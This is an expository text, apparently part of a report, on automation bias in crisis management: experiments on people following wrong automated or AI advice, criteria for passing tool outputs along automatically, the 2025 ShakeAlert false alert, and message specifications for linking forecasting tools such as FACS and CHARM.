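In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater when software took over more of a step, or took over later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each measure they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently results rose or fell with more automation, but not by how much.

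| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The evidence that more automation reduces workload is mixed. Of the twelve experiments that asked people about their workload, six found that it fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found that it rose. A designer who justifies an automatic link between tools by the time it saves should therefore measure that saving.

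Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The icing experiment, one of the 18, agrees with this. But only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown, and at most six of those included the shift, so the figure is based on very little data.

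Most of the participants were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. A regional crisis centre where six agencies share a map is more complex than a task with four gauges. The experiments identify a danger to look for, but their correlations shouldn't be used to predict how a particular control room will perform.

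### Experiments with newer AI systems

Doctors have since taken part in several experiments with AI advice. They are a reasonable stand-in for crisis managers because they make consequential decisions from incomplete information and are accountable for the results. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using GPT-4o, then one of the language models behind ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases after a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult error-free advice, and the other could consult advice with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

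GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but that matters little because the researchers decided where the errors went. A more important limitation is that both groups had AI advice. Physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but the trial did not test whether they did worse than they would have without AI advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises another experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

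| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Suggestions in the test were wrong 12 times in 40. Real products may err less often, and a radiologist might behave differently with a patient waiting.

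The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without advice. The pilots had shown the same pattern two decades earlier, using quite different software.

An experiment with future army officers comes closer to crisis command. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. When the AI advice was wrong and the picture could have shown them this, cadets changed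 to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible.

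Unlike most others, the experiment also compared AI advice with advice from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, and the public's two rates were similarly close. This matters when choosing between an automatic link and a staff team, because a commander who receives a finished picture from a multi-agency information cell may accept its mistakes just as readily. The groups in The Hague put wrong numbers on their maps without using any automation.

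### When people check, and when they reject good advice

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Crisis managers are experts with a great deal at stake, so the percentages from students and online workers probably exaggerate how often managers would accept an obviously wrong result.

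The evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' use of AI, concludes from earlier research that the effect may depend on the task.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for the bias in working clinics by comparing notes from physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes from physicians who hadn't. A computer classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the assessments. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how physicians would respond to a badly wrong assessment.

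People also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their reasoning, even though the model did well on its own, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

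Kahn and colleagues also report that their participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. The 1,592 trials reported for the public are about as many as one would expect if the researchers had included every easier trial with AI advice. If so, many participants must have had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. The researchers also note that participants may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

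Unjustified distrust could cancel out the benefit of a link for a crisis manager. A director who doesn't believe the bed forecast will open FACS and CHARM herself, so she will have as much to read as before and will also have to reconcile it with the forecast.

### What a chain adds

These experiments suggest several ways that chaining tools together could worsen people's judgment, although none of them fed one tool's result into another before showing it to a person.

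Results are harder to check when they pass through a chain of tools. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, but a director who doubts the number of beds would have to open CHARM, find the file of arrivals it used, then open FACS and examine the assumptions behind that file, perhaps with a password from another agency. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI result when it is harder to verify. Error rates may therefore be higher with a chain of tools than they were for the students, even if experts make fewer errors than students.

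When the director sees only the final forecast, she also can't learn which tool to distrust. Suppose the forecast is 15 beds too low in January. FACS may have predicted too few patients, or CHARM may have underestimated how long they would stay. If she saw both results every week, she might notice that FACS goes wrong after school holidays and treat it with caution then. With only the final number, she can't tell when it is likely to be wrong, so she can only trust every forecast a little less, including the good ones. The two tools' errors may also cancel out for months, so that the chain seems accurate even though both tools are faulty.

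Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A director is therefore less likely to be checking the results when a usually dependable chain of tools fails.

Agreement between tools can also mislead a manager. For example, STAMINA's social-media tool was meant to feed both the map and the early warning system. A manager might see an alert for a city, find a surge of posts about fever there on the map, and conclude that a second source has confirmed the alert. But the same posts may have caused both. If they were jokes about a football team with "Saturday fever", both displays would be wrong. Tools that use the same case counts or weather forecast can share an error even if they aren't linked. The analysts in The Hague had a similar problem when they worked from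 one colleague's file.

A manager can avoid this mistake only if she knows where each result came from. She can probably remember this for two tools, but when a message broker connects a dozen, very few people outside the technical team will know which results are independent.

### Training, accountability and explanations

Warning people about automation bias helps with one kind of error, following wrong prompts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the flying tasks with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the others in pairs. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts, according to Skitka's NASA report. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

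The training did not reduce omission errors, probably because people can check a wrong prompt, but nothing reminds them to look when no prompt appears. A crisis centre that relies on training may therefore teach its staff to question alerts and still miss an outbreak that triggers no alert.

Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the screen, but deputies in a crisis centre have other work too. A second person who signs off on a forecast is unlikely to catch many errors unless they have the time and the duty to examine it separately.

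The physicians in the GPT-4o trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no comparison group without the course, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of an automation-bias error were about 90% lower among those further along in their training. The sample was tiny, but Dratsch's experiment also found less automation bias among more experienced radiologists. Linked tools may weaken this protection because they take away managers' regular practice in estimating bed numbers.

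The evidence on accountability is less clear. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots formally accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis of their data, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Crisis managers already answer to ministers, inquiries and courts, so adding a formal sign-off is unlikely to change how they read a forecast.

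*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations of how a tool reached its result don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of that review, the measures that work best make people think critically about a result and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. In a chain of tools, the value of an explanation also depends on whether the earlier results are right. CHARM could accurately explain that it predicts spare beds in the region because fewer patients will arrive, but the explanation would be worthless if FACS had got the number of patients wrong.

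These remedies all assume that the person is at fault. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that even the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what happened, and that training doesn't address every cause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users. If a region's procedures allow ten minutes between the bed forecast and the decision on surgery, a director who needs twenty minutes to check the forecast will not check it, however well she was trained.

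## Choosing which results to pass on automatically

If a director has ten minutes for a check that takes twenty, her region can give her more time, make the check quicker, or decide beforehand that the forecast may pass to the next tool unchecked. Skipping the check is sensible for some results and reckless for others, even when they come from the same tool, so someone has to decide for each result. The list of outputs that a control room makes to measure its reading load is a good starting point, because it already shows who reads each output and for which decision.

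### The four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that software can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Software can do a little or a lot at each stage. At the deciding stage, for example, it might list every possible action, recommend one, or choose one without asking anybody. Links between crisis tools can fall at any of the four:

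| Stage | What the software takes over | A link at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collecting data and delivering them | River gauges send their readings to a flood model |
| Analysing | Working out what the data mean, or predicting what comes next | FACS sends daily patient arrivals to CHARM, which predicts the beds needed |
| Deciding | Proposing or choosing an action | The bed forecast goes to a scheduling tool, which picks operations to cancel |
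| Acting | Carrying out the action | The list of cancelled operations goes to a messaging system, which texts the patients |

The stage depends on what the downstream tool does with the result. A forecast that the river will reach 4.2 metres is part of the analysis if it goes to a map, but it starts an action if it goes to a system that sounds sirens above 4 metres. The designer also has to check what every later tool in the chain does, because someone who connects FACS to CHARM may not know that a colleague has already connected CHARM to the scheduling tool.

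Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers first consider how automation affects people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then consider its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For crisis tools, reversing that order is probably quicker, since an unreliable forecast isn't worth passing on automatically however much reading it saves. But the effects on people are a good reason to be stricter about automating the later stages. In the experiments on automated advice, people coped worst with a failure when software had gone beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

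SAPEA argues that such models assume one operator in a stable setting, but a crisis involves many people and tools. For example, a hospital's software might reserve six ambulances that the fire service's software has also included in its plan, even though each link could look harmless to the agency that built it.

### Five questions about each result

Once the designer knows what the downstream tool will do, five questions help decide whether to build the link:

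1. Does anyone have time to check the result before it is too late to act on it?
2. What would a wrong result cost, and could anyone undo the damage?
3. How often has the upstream tool been right in conditions like the present ones?
4. Could the person who would check the result detect an error in it?
5. Does the result settle whose interests come first?

The time available to check a result depends on the action as well as the hazard. Suppose a flood will reach the riverside streets in six hours and evacuating them takes four. The commander has two hours to decide, which is enough for a 20-minute check. If a flash flood will arrive in 45 minutes and the evacuation takes 40, the evacuation would finish too late if the commander waited for the same check.

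An error is reversible if someone will notice it in time and can undo it without too much trouble or harm. A wrong bed forecast on a map does little harm if a better one replaces it before the director's meeting. Texts cancelling 200 patients' operations are harder to undo, because some patients will have made new plans by the time the hospitals offer them their old slots back. An error also does more harm if it is repeated. If somebody types the wrong infection rate into FACS, a link will pass on a wrong forecast every day until someone finds the mistake.

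A tool can be accurate on average but often wrong on the days that matter. If one day in ten brings high water, a river model that is right on every ordinary day and wrong on half the high-water days is still right 95% of the time. The designer should therefore judge the model only on high-water days, though there may be very few of them. SAPEA warns that a flood forecasting system that performs well in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology, sensors or historical data. AI models also tend to give overly high confidence figures when conditions have changed since their training, so a high figure is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

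In a new crisis, there may be no record. According to SAPEA, reviews published in 2020 already covered more than 700 AI models for COVID-19, and later checks found pervasive bias. The data often came from well-off patients, so the models performed poorly for vulnerable groups.

Some results can never build a track record of accuracy, because no later measurement can show whether they were right. SAPEA describes two methods that used the same datasets to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Many of the communes that one method ranked as the most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable according to the other. If either ranking were passed automatically to a tool that allocates aid, the allocation would therefore depend on a choice of method that nobody can test.

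An approval step helps only if the person approving has something to compare the result with and knows enough to notice a discrepancy. The fourth question matters because people often add this step simply to feel safe. An epidemiologist would notice something odd if FACS predicted 900 admissions in a borough that had 90 last week, but she couldn't tell from the curve that the simulation assumes too few contacts between schoolchildren. SAPEA similarly says that people can control AI advice only if they can understand and question it. If nobody could detect the error, an approval step delays the result and makes a manager responsible for something she couldn't judge, and an automatic comparison with yesterday's ward reports would do more good.

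The fifth question concerns values. *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response* (Shearer, Moss and colleagues, 2020) proposes a decision model that would combine early estimates of how easily a disease spreads and how severe it is with simulations of possible responses. Its example is the use of antiviral drugs against pandemic influenza in Australia. Simulations suggest that handing out antivirals widely might stop a severe virus that spreads slowly. Against a mild virus that spreads fast, the drugs would help the patients who took them but wouldn't slow the pandemic. Software can do this comparison well and repeat it whenever new data arrive. However, Shearer and colleagues don't expect any such model to capture all the social, political and ethical considerations. They want it to give decision makers options to choose from rather than a single best strategy.

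A setting can also hide a value judgment. Whoever sets the point at which CHARM converts surgical wards decides how long surgical patients keep their beds. People can make such choices in advance, as Japan's nuclear regulator did when it fixed the distances for evacuation, and software can then apply them quickly. The designer has to find these settings and have someone with the authority to do so approve them.

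### What SAPEA would leave to people

SAPEA concludes that AI excels at the standardised, data-intensive tasks that arise in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. Its examples include environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and processing social media posts. It would leave people to handle moral trade-offs, unprecedented crises, decisions that depend on local knowledge and building trust between agencies. It also thinks people are better than current AI at judging whether a source is reliable, particularly in a conflict, where someone may have manipulated the information.

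Most of the tasks it gives to AI are at the gathering and analysing stages, but the stage alone doesn't determine whether a result should be passed on automatically. Assessing damage from satellite images is analysis, yet a model trained on one type of building does worse on another. An automatic link that worked in last year's flood may therefore need a person's approval after this year's earthquake.

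The division of work between people and software can also change during a response. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used AI systems from the ORCHID research project to sort and locate reports from the public. Under severe time pressure, its responders had the software produce a first plan, which they refined and tested. The software kept monitoring the plan and checking whether its assumptions still held. SAPEA reports that this freed responders to try several scenarios, and that the division may need to change with people's workload. But this was a single deployment without a comparison group, and Nick Jennings, who co-wrote the SAPEA report, helped develop the idea of human–AI teams behind the deployment.

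SAPEA distinguishes systems that wait for a person's approval, systems that act within set bounds while a person supervises, and systems that run without routine oversight. It found no evidence yet on which type suits which crisis-management task.

In some cases, EU law may determine whether a result can be passed on automatically. SAPEA reads the AI Act as prohibiting systems without human oversight for high-risk uses. These include AI that dispatches emergency services, sets their priorities or triages emergency patients, but not general early-warning tools unless they directly affect dispatch. A flood forecast sent to a map would probably not be covered, but it might be if it went to an AI tool that sends out fire engines. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply before December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

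### Comparing the costs

A designer can also estimate whether a link would do more good than harm. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a method for deciding whether a person or automation should detect failures. It uses the chances that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the harm done by wrong decisions, the benefit of right ones, and how often failures occur. A simpler version works for links. All the figures below are invented.

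Suppose a control room has no time to read 30% of a tool's outputs. Each unread output costs 10 units on average, because somebody learns too late about something she could have acted on. 5% of outputs are wrong, and readers miss 40% of the errors in the outputs they read. If an error that gets through costs E, the average cost per output of reading by hand is

0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.40 × E = 3 + 0.014E

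With a link, no output goes unused, but the automatic checks stop only a fifth of the errors and the other 80% pass. The average cost is

0.05 × 0.80 × E = 0.04E

The link and reading by hand do the same expected harm per output when 3 = 0.026E, where E is the harm done by an error, so the link is better when E is below about 115. If E is 50, the expected harm per output is 2 with the link and 3.7 with reading by hand. If E is 1,000, it is 40 with the link and 17 with reading by hand. Whatever unit is used, these figures favor the link unless an error does more than about 11.5 times as much harm as an unread output.

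The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | The link is better until E is about |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| A second reader cuts the unread share from 30% to 10% | 45 |
| A new disease raises the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 20% | 29 |
| Better automatic checks let through 40% of errors instead of 80% | 500 |

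The new disease in the third row also gives managers more to read, but even if that doubled the unread share to 60%, the limit would rise only from 29 to about 47. A link that was worthwhile during seasonal flu might therefore do more harm than good in the first months of a pandemic, however busy the staff are.

The last row suggests that improving the checks could be more useful than arguing about whether to have a link. Readers who skip 30% of outputs and miss 40% of the errors in the rest would act on 28% of all errors. If the checks let through less than 28%, the link would be better however much harm an error did.

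This calculation ignores the fact that readers sometimes reject correct results. If they rejected 5% of the correct ones they read, at a cost of 10 each, the limit would rise to about 128. Counting the value of the readers' time would also favour the link, while counting the skills they would lose without practice would favour reading by hand. Few control rooms know their own figures, although an exercise with planted errors would give a rough estimate of how many their readers miss. If E is within a factor of two or three of the limit, the calculation is too rough to settle the choice.

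### Between a full link and none

The designer doesn't have to choose between an unrestricted link and reading everything by hand.

A *link with notice* passes the result on at once and notifies a named person, who can correct it afterwards. This suits results whose errors are easy to undo. For example, the FACS curve could go straight to CHARM while an epidemiologist receives a message with the predicted peak and last week's actual admissions. If she finds a mistake an hour later, she can rerun both tools before the director's meeting.

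A *link with veto* holds the result for a set time, perhaps 30 minutes, and then passes it on unless somebody stops it. No approval is necessary, so a busy office doesn't block the chain. The danger is that nobody looks at the results, in which case the veto only makes the link half an hour slower. Suppose, in the example above, that the duty officer opens 70% of the results during the waiting period and catches 60% of the errors in those she opens. She then stops 42% of the errors that got past the automatic checks. The expected loss falls from 0.04E to about 0.023E, and the link is better than reading by hand until E is about 326. This estimate is optimistic, because she and the software will tend to catch the same obvious errors, and because it ignores any harm caused by waiting.

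She also has to recognise when to use her veto. SAPEA recommends explicit criteria for overriding a system, a log of decisions and rehearsals of how to escalate a problem. A written rule such as "stop the forecast if it differs from the ward count by more than 20%" is easier to follow at four in the morning than an instruction to use judgment.

A *link within set limits* passes ordinary results automatically and stops for a person to review them when something is unusual. FACS might send its curve to CHARM only if predicted admissions are between half and twice last week's figure and the hospital data are less than a day old. Limits can also apply to actions. The bed forecast could trigger a request for up to ten extra nurses, but not the cancellation of surgery.

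Limits don't catch a plausible error, such as a forecast of 40 beds when the region will need 60. They will also stop many correct results during a real surge, when staff have the least time to review them. Wider limits would stop fewer correct results but let more errors through. A control room could test the limits on data from an earlier epidemic to see how often they would have stopped the chain and whether it has enough staff to review the stopped results. How to show staff these results and get their approval is a separate design problem.

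### A bed forecast and an evacuation order

The five questions give different answers for a hospital-bed forecast that goes to a map and for a flood forecast that would trigger an evacuation order:

| | Bed forecast shown on a map | Evacuation order triggered by a flood forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Analysing | Acting |
| Time to check | Days | Perhaps two hours |
| Cost of an error | Low until someone acts on it, and a new forecast can correct it | High, and hard to undo once people are on the road |
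| Record in like conditions | Staff can compare it with actual beds every week | Severe floods are rare, so there are few cases |
| Can a person detect an error? | Often, from ward reports | Sometimes, by calling the dam or looking at the gauges |
| Are values at stake? | Yes, in the rule for converting surgical wards | Yes, in who has to leave and who gets help first |
| Reasonable choice | Link within limits, with notice | Link the forecast to a map and a draft order, which a commander approves |

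The bed forecast stays in the first column as long as only the map uses it. If the region also connects it to the scheduling tool, an error could cancel operations, so the designer has to answer the questions again.

A good argument for having a commander decide the second case is that she has two hours and can call the dam. The serious harm from a wrong evacuation is a weaker argument, because people could also die if nobody reads a flood forecast. Both numbers in the calculation therefore go up, and their ratio may not change much. The region can link the forecast to an alarm on the commander's phone so that she doesn't miss it. The alarm is also automatic, but a false one takes only a few minutes of her time.

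If a dam bursts and the water will reach the same town in ten minutes, automatic sirens could be the right choice, because the manager would no longer have time to check whether the forecast was wrong.

### When seconds rule out confirmation

Earthquake early warning gives people even less time. Sensors near the source detect the first waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and phones sound an alarm before the strongest shaking arrives. That shaking travels at roughly 3 to 4 kilometres a second, so it reaches a town 40 kilometres away in little more than ten seconds, some of which are spent on detection. Waiting for a person to approve the warning would make it useless there. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates in California, Oregon and Washington, therefore sends warnings from the sensors to the phones without human approval.

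At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there had been no earthquake. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received an instruction to drop, cover and hold on, Reuters reported.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The processing centre misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's safeguards against false signals of this kind were insufficient.

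Accounts differ on when the report was withdrawn. KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025) says it was gone from the USGS website by 8:20 a.m., while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says it was cancelled about an hour after the alert. In either case, the correction came too late for anyone who had already taken cover.

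The false warning doesn't show that the link was a mistake. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that this was the first "through and through" false alert, although earlier ones had reached more people than they should have. Most people who take cover for nothing lose a minute or two, and a person who waits for confirmation during a real earthquake may be injured. The false warning could do more harm later if people start ignoring alerts. In a letter to the survey's director, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) wrote that the incident had confused emergency managers as well as the public, and asked which criteria determine whether alerts go out.

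When no person can check a result, the automatic checks have to be good, and the Nevada case shows one way they can fail. Several stations that agree are strong evidence only if their faults are unrelated. Suppose each of five stations has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a false reading in any given minute. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five do so together is one in a thousand million million. But if a communications fault has already affected three of them, only the other two have to go wrong, and the chance rises to one in a million for every minute that the fault lasts. (These probabilities are invented.)

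USGS is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, and wants to avoid slowing down real warnings. One possibility would be to alert nearby towns at once but hold the warning for distant places for ten seconds, since shaking from Carson City would have taken over a minute to reach the Bay Area. By then, more stations should have recorded a real earthquake, and if they hadn't, the software could cancel the distant warning before anyone received it. This would work only where there are enough stations. ShakeAlert's own network of nearly 1,700 stations covers its three states, but for Nevada it uses data from elsewhere, according to a press report reposted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin.

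## Specifying the link between two tools

The false Nevada earthquake began with bad readings, but a link between tools can also introduce errors when the original result is correct. Even if FACS forecasts admissions correctly, CHARM may apply the figure to the wrong region or week. The teams running the two tools therefore have to agree in writing how to send the forecast, what information to include with it and what CHARM should do when some of that information is missing.

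### Direct connections and message brokers

The simplest link is a direct connection, in which FACS writes a file, CHARM reads it, and the two teams agree on the details. But n tools form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tools may need 45 two-way connections, and an eleventh could add ten more. Each connection has its own file format and its own contact person for when it fails.

With a message broker, each tool needs only one connection, to the broker. It publishes its results on a named *topic*, such as "admissions forecast, north region", and any tool that needs those results reads the topic. The 16 components that Bakalos and colleagues list for STAMINA would need up to 120 direct connections, or 16 with a broker.

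These maximums assume that every tool exchanges data with every other, which is unlikely. CHARM has no use for a forecast of West Nile virus, for example. If only 12 of the 45 pairs exchange anything, a broker saves two connections but adds software to maintain, so direct connections may be the better choice.

STAMINA's broker is Apache Kafka, a widely used open-source program. The developers fix the topics in advance, and a tool that needs a result as input reads the corresponding topic. Each country would run its own copy of the platform, partly so that it could handle sensitive data properly, and the copies could exchange messages through Kafka.

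Even with a broker, if every tool kept its own format, a tool that read five topics would need five converters. For stored data, STAMINA uses a common data model, which fixes each item's name and how it is recorded. Hospitals and agencies can supply data in almost any format, and a data-management tool cleans, labels and converts it. One hospital's "adm_date" and another's "day of entry" could then become the same field.

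The owner of a historical dataset decides which organisations may see it. STAMINA records these permissions on a private blockchain, a shared record that each data supplier keeps a copy of. When somebody requests a dataset, the data-management tool checks the permissions and releases or withholds the data. Many of the suppliers did not want health data to leave their country, so the design has a separate blockchain for each country.

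Live topics also need rules, including who may publish on them. STAMINA's users can run a training exercise with simulated data during a real outbreak. If the exercise published its simulated patients on the real admissions topic, CHARM would find beds for them as if they were real.

When a broker fails, every link that uses it stops, whereas a broken direct connection affects only one pair of tools. Running copies of the broker on several machines reduces this risk. A broker also makes it easy to lose track of which tools read a topic. If the FACS team switched from daily to weekly totals without knowing that CHARM used them, the CHARM team might find out only when the bed forecast jumped. A register of each topic's readers would help, as would a rule that a changed quantity gets a new topic.

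A lack of messages on the admissions topic is also ambiguous, because FACS may have crashed or may have no new forecast to send to CHARM. The specification should therefore state when each forecast is due, such as by 7 a.m. every day, and what CHARM does if one is late.

### What a prediction message must contain

A broker would deliver the number 38, but CHARM can't use it safely unless the message also specifies what it refers to. The middle column of this table is a complete message for one day of a FACS forecast, with invented details. A real forecast would contain a value for each day.

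| Field | Example message | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | North-0412, replaces North-0411 | CHARM keeps using a forecast that FACS has corrected |
| Status | Real | CHARM plans beds for patients in an exercise |
| Quantity and unit | New COVID-19 hospital admissions, patients per day | CHARM reads infections as admissions |
| Place | All hospitals in the north region | CHARM counts residents whom hospitals elsewhere will treat |
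| Time issued | 2 November 2026, 06:00 | Nobody can tell which of two forecasts is newer |
| Time predicted | 23 November 2026 | CHARM puts the patients in the wrong week |
| Value and interval | 38, with a 90% interval of 24 to 57 | CHARM treats a rough estimate as exact |
| Model version | FACS 2.3, settings file 14 | Nobody can find the forecasts that a faulty version produced |
| Input data | Hospital reports up to 31 October | Two forecasts from the same reports look like independent evidence |
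| Assumed policy | Schools open, visits to care homes banned | A downstream tool counts the same measure twice |
| Expiry time | 3 November 2026, 07:00 | An old forecast stays on the map when FACS stops working |

The interval needs its probability, because a range of 24 to 57 means something different at 50% than at 90%. The assumed policy should be stated as specific measures. "Present restrictions continue" is clear on the day FACS issues the forecast, but after the government changes the restrictions, a reader can't tell which ones the forecast assumed.

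The two teams also have to decide, for each field, what happens if it is empty. CHARM could run without the model version and add a note that it is missing. Without the place or the quantity, it should reject the message and alert a named person. Filling the gap with a default, such as the whole region when the message names no place, is risky because the guess will usually be right, and people may not discover the problem until a wrong guess does harm.

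### Errors that pass a format check

A format check confirms that a message has the expected fields and that each contains the right kind of entry, such as a date or a whole number. It would catch the word "many" in the admissions field but miss the errors below.

CHARM could read FACS's forecast of infections as hospital admissions, because FACS forecasts both as whole numbers, one for each day. Suppose a region expects 30 new infections a day early in an outbreak, and 5% of infected people need hospital care. One or two patients will arrive each day. If CHARM reads the wrong series, it admits 30 a day, or 210 a week, and the director may cancel surgery to make room for patients who will never come. Thirty admissions a day looks reasonable, so the error is harder to notice than it would be later in the epidemic, when it would produce thousands a day.

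CHARM can prevent this by accepting only messages that state the exact quantity and unit it needs. Comparing the forecast with the hospitals' actual admissions last week would also expose the error. This check needs actual admissions because last week's forecast would contain the same error if the link had used the wrong series from the start.

Suppose FACS issues a forecast at 6 a.m. and CHARM uses it at 6:30. At 9 a.m., an epidemiologist finds a typing error in the infection rate and issues a correction. If CHARM runs only once a day, the director's map at 10 a.m. still shows a bed forecast calculated from the uncorrected infection forecast. The bed forecast looks current because CHARM produced it that morning.

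When FACS corrects a forecast, the correction has to identify the message it replaces, and CHARM has to run again when the correction arrives. CHARM's own message should list the FACS message it used, so that the map can mark the bed forecast as out of date until CHARM has rerun. CHARM should use the time of issue, rather than the order of arrival, to determine which forecast is current. Kafka keeps messages for a set period so that a tool that has been offline can catch up, so if CHARM has been off all weekend, it may begin with Saturday's forecast.

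A downstream tool can count a measure twice if the forecast it receives already includes that measure. FACS can simulate different restrictions, so it may produce one curve with schools open and another with schools closed. Suppose 60 patients a day would arrive with schools open and 42 with schools closed, a 30% reduction. If a tool that estimates the benefit of closing schools receives the figure of 42, with nothing to indicate that it already includes the closure, it will take off another 30% and predict about 29 patients a day. If the hospitals can take 35 a day, the region will wrongly appear safe.

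A director can make the opposite mistake with the same figure. If hospitals can take 45 patients a day and the forecast is 42, the director might decide to keep schools open, although the forecast holds only if they close. Both the director and the tool therefore need the assumed policy along with the forecast, and the tool should reject any forecast that already includes the measure it is about to evaluate.

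### Agreeing on what words mean

Naming the quantity helps only if both teams define it the same way. For example, hospitals may differ on whether a patient transferred from another hospital counts as a new admission. A forecast based on one definition would then be wrong for a bed model based on the other, even though both quantities are called "admissions".

Software developers sometimes deal with this by writing an *ontology*, which defines concepts and the relations between them in a formal language, so that programs can use the definitions and detect contradictions. Gangemi and colleagues built a prototype for the European Crisis Management Platform with a core module of general crisis terms and separate modules for particular fields, starting with public health. The core includes the United Nations' 38 official terms for disaster risk and their definitions.

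The ontology keeps the United Nations' distinction between a hazard and a hazardous event, which could stop a map from showing a permanent risk as an outbreak in progress. The health module also separates the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* from the disease it can cause. This matters when tools exchange counts, because many people carry the bacterium without becoming ill. The ontology can also record a measurement's scale and source along with its value, so that a severity of 3 out of 5 isn't read as 3 out of 10.

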